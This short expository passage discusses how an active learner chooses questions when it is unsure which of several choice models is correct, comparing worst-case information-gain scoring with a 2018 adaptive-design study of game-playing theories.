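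A more cautious learner could score each query by its lowest expected gain across the choice models. The query with ten buses would then score 0.013, the same as the query with one bus, so the learner would have no reason to add copies. But this rule may reject queries that are very informative under the correct model. The learner also still needs to interpret the answers using more than one model.

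Keeping several models helps only if one of them is approximately right. *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2018) used information gain to design a two-player game that would distinguish three theories of how people play. The researchers ran five versions of the game with different payoffs and probabilities. One theory fitted the data best overall, but not in every version, so they added a fourth, in which people learn by trial and error. It fitted better than the original three. A learner that had asked only the most informative question for distinguishing the original theories would have had less reason to look for a fourth.
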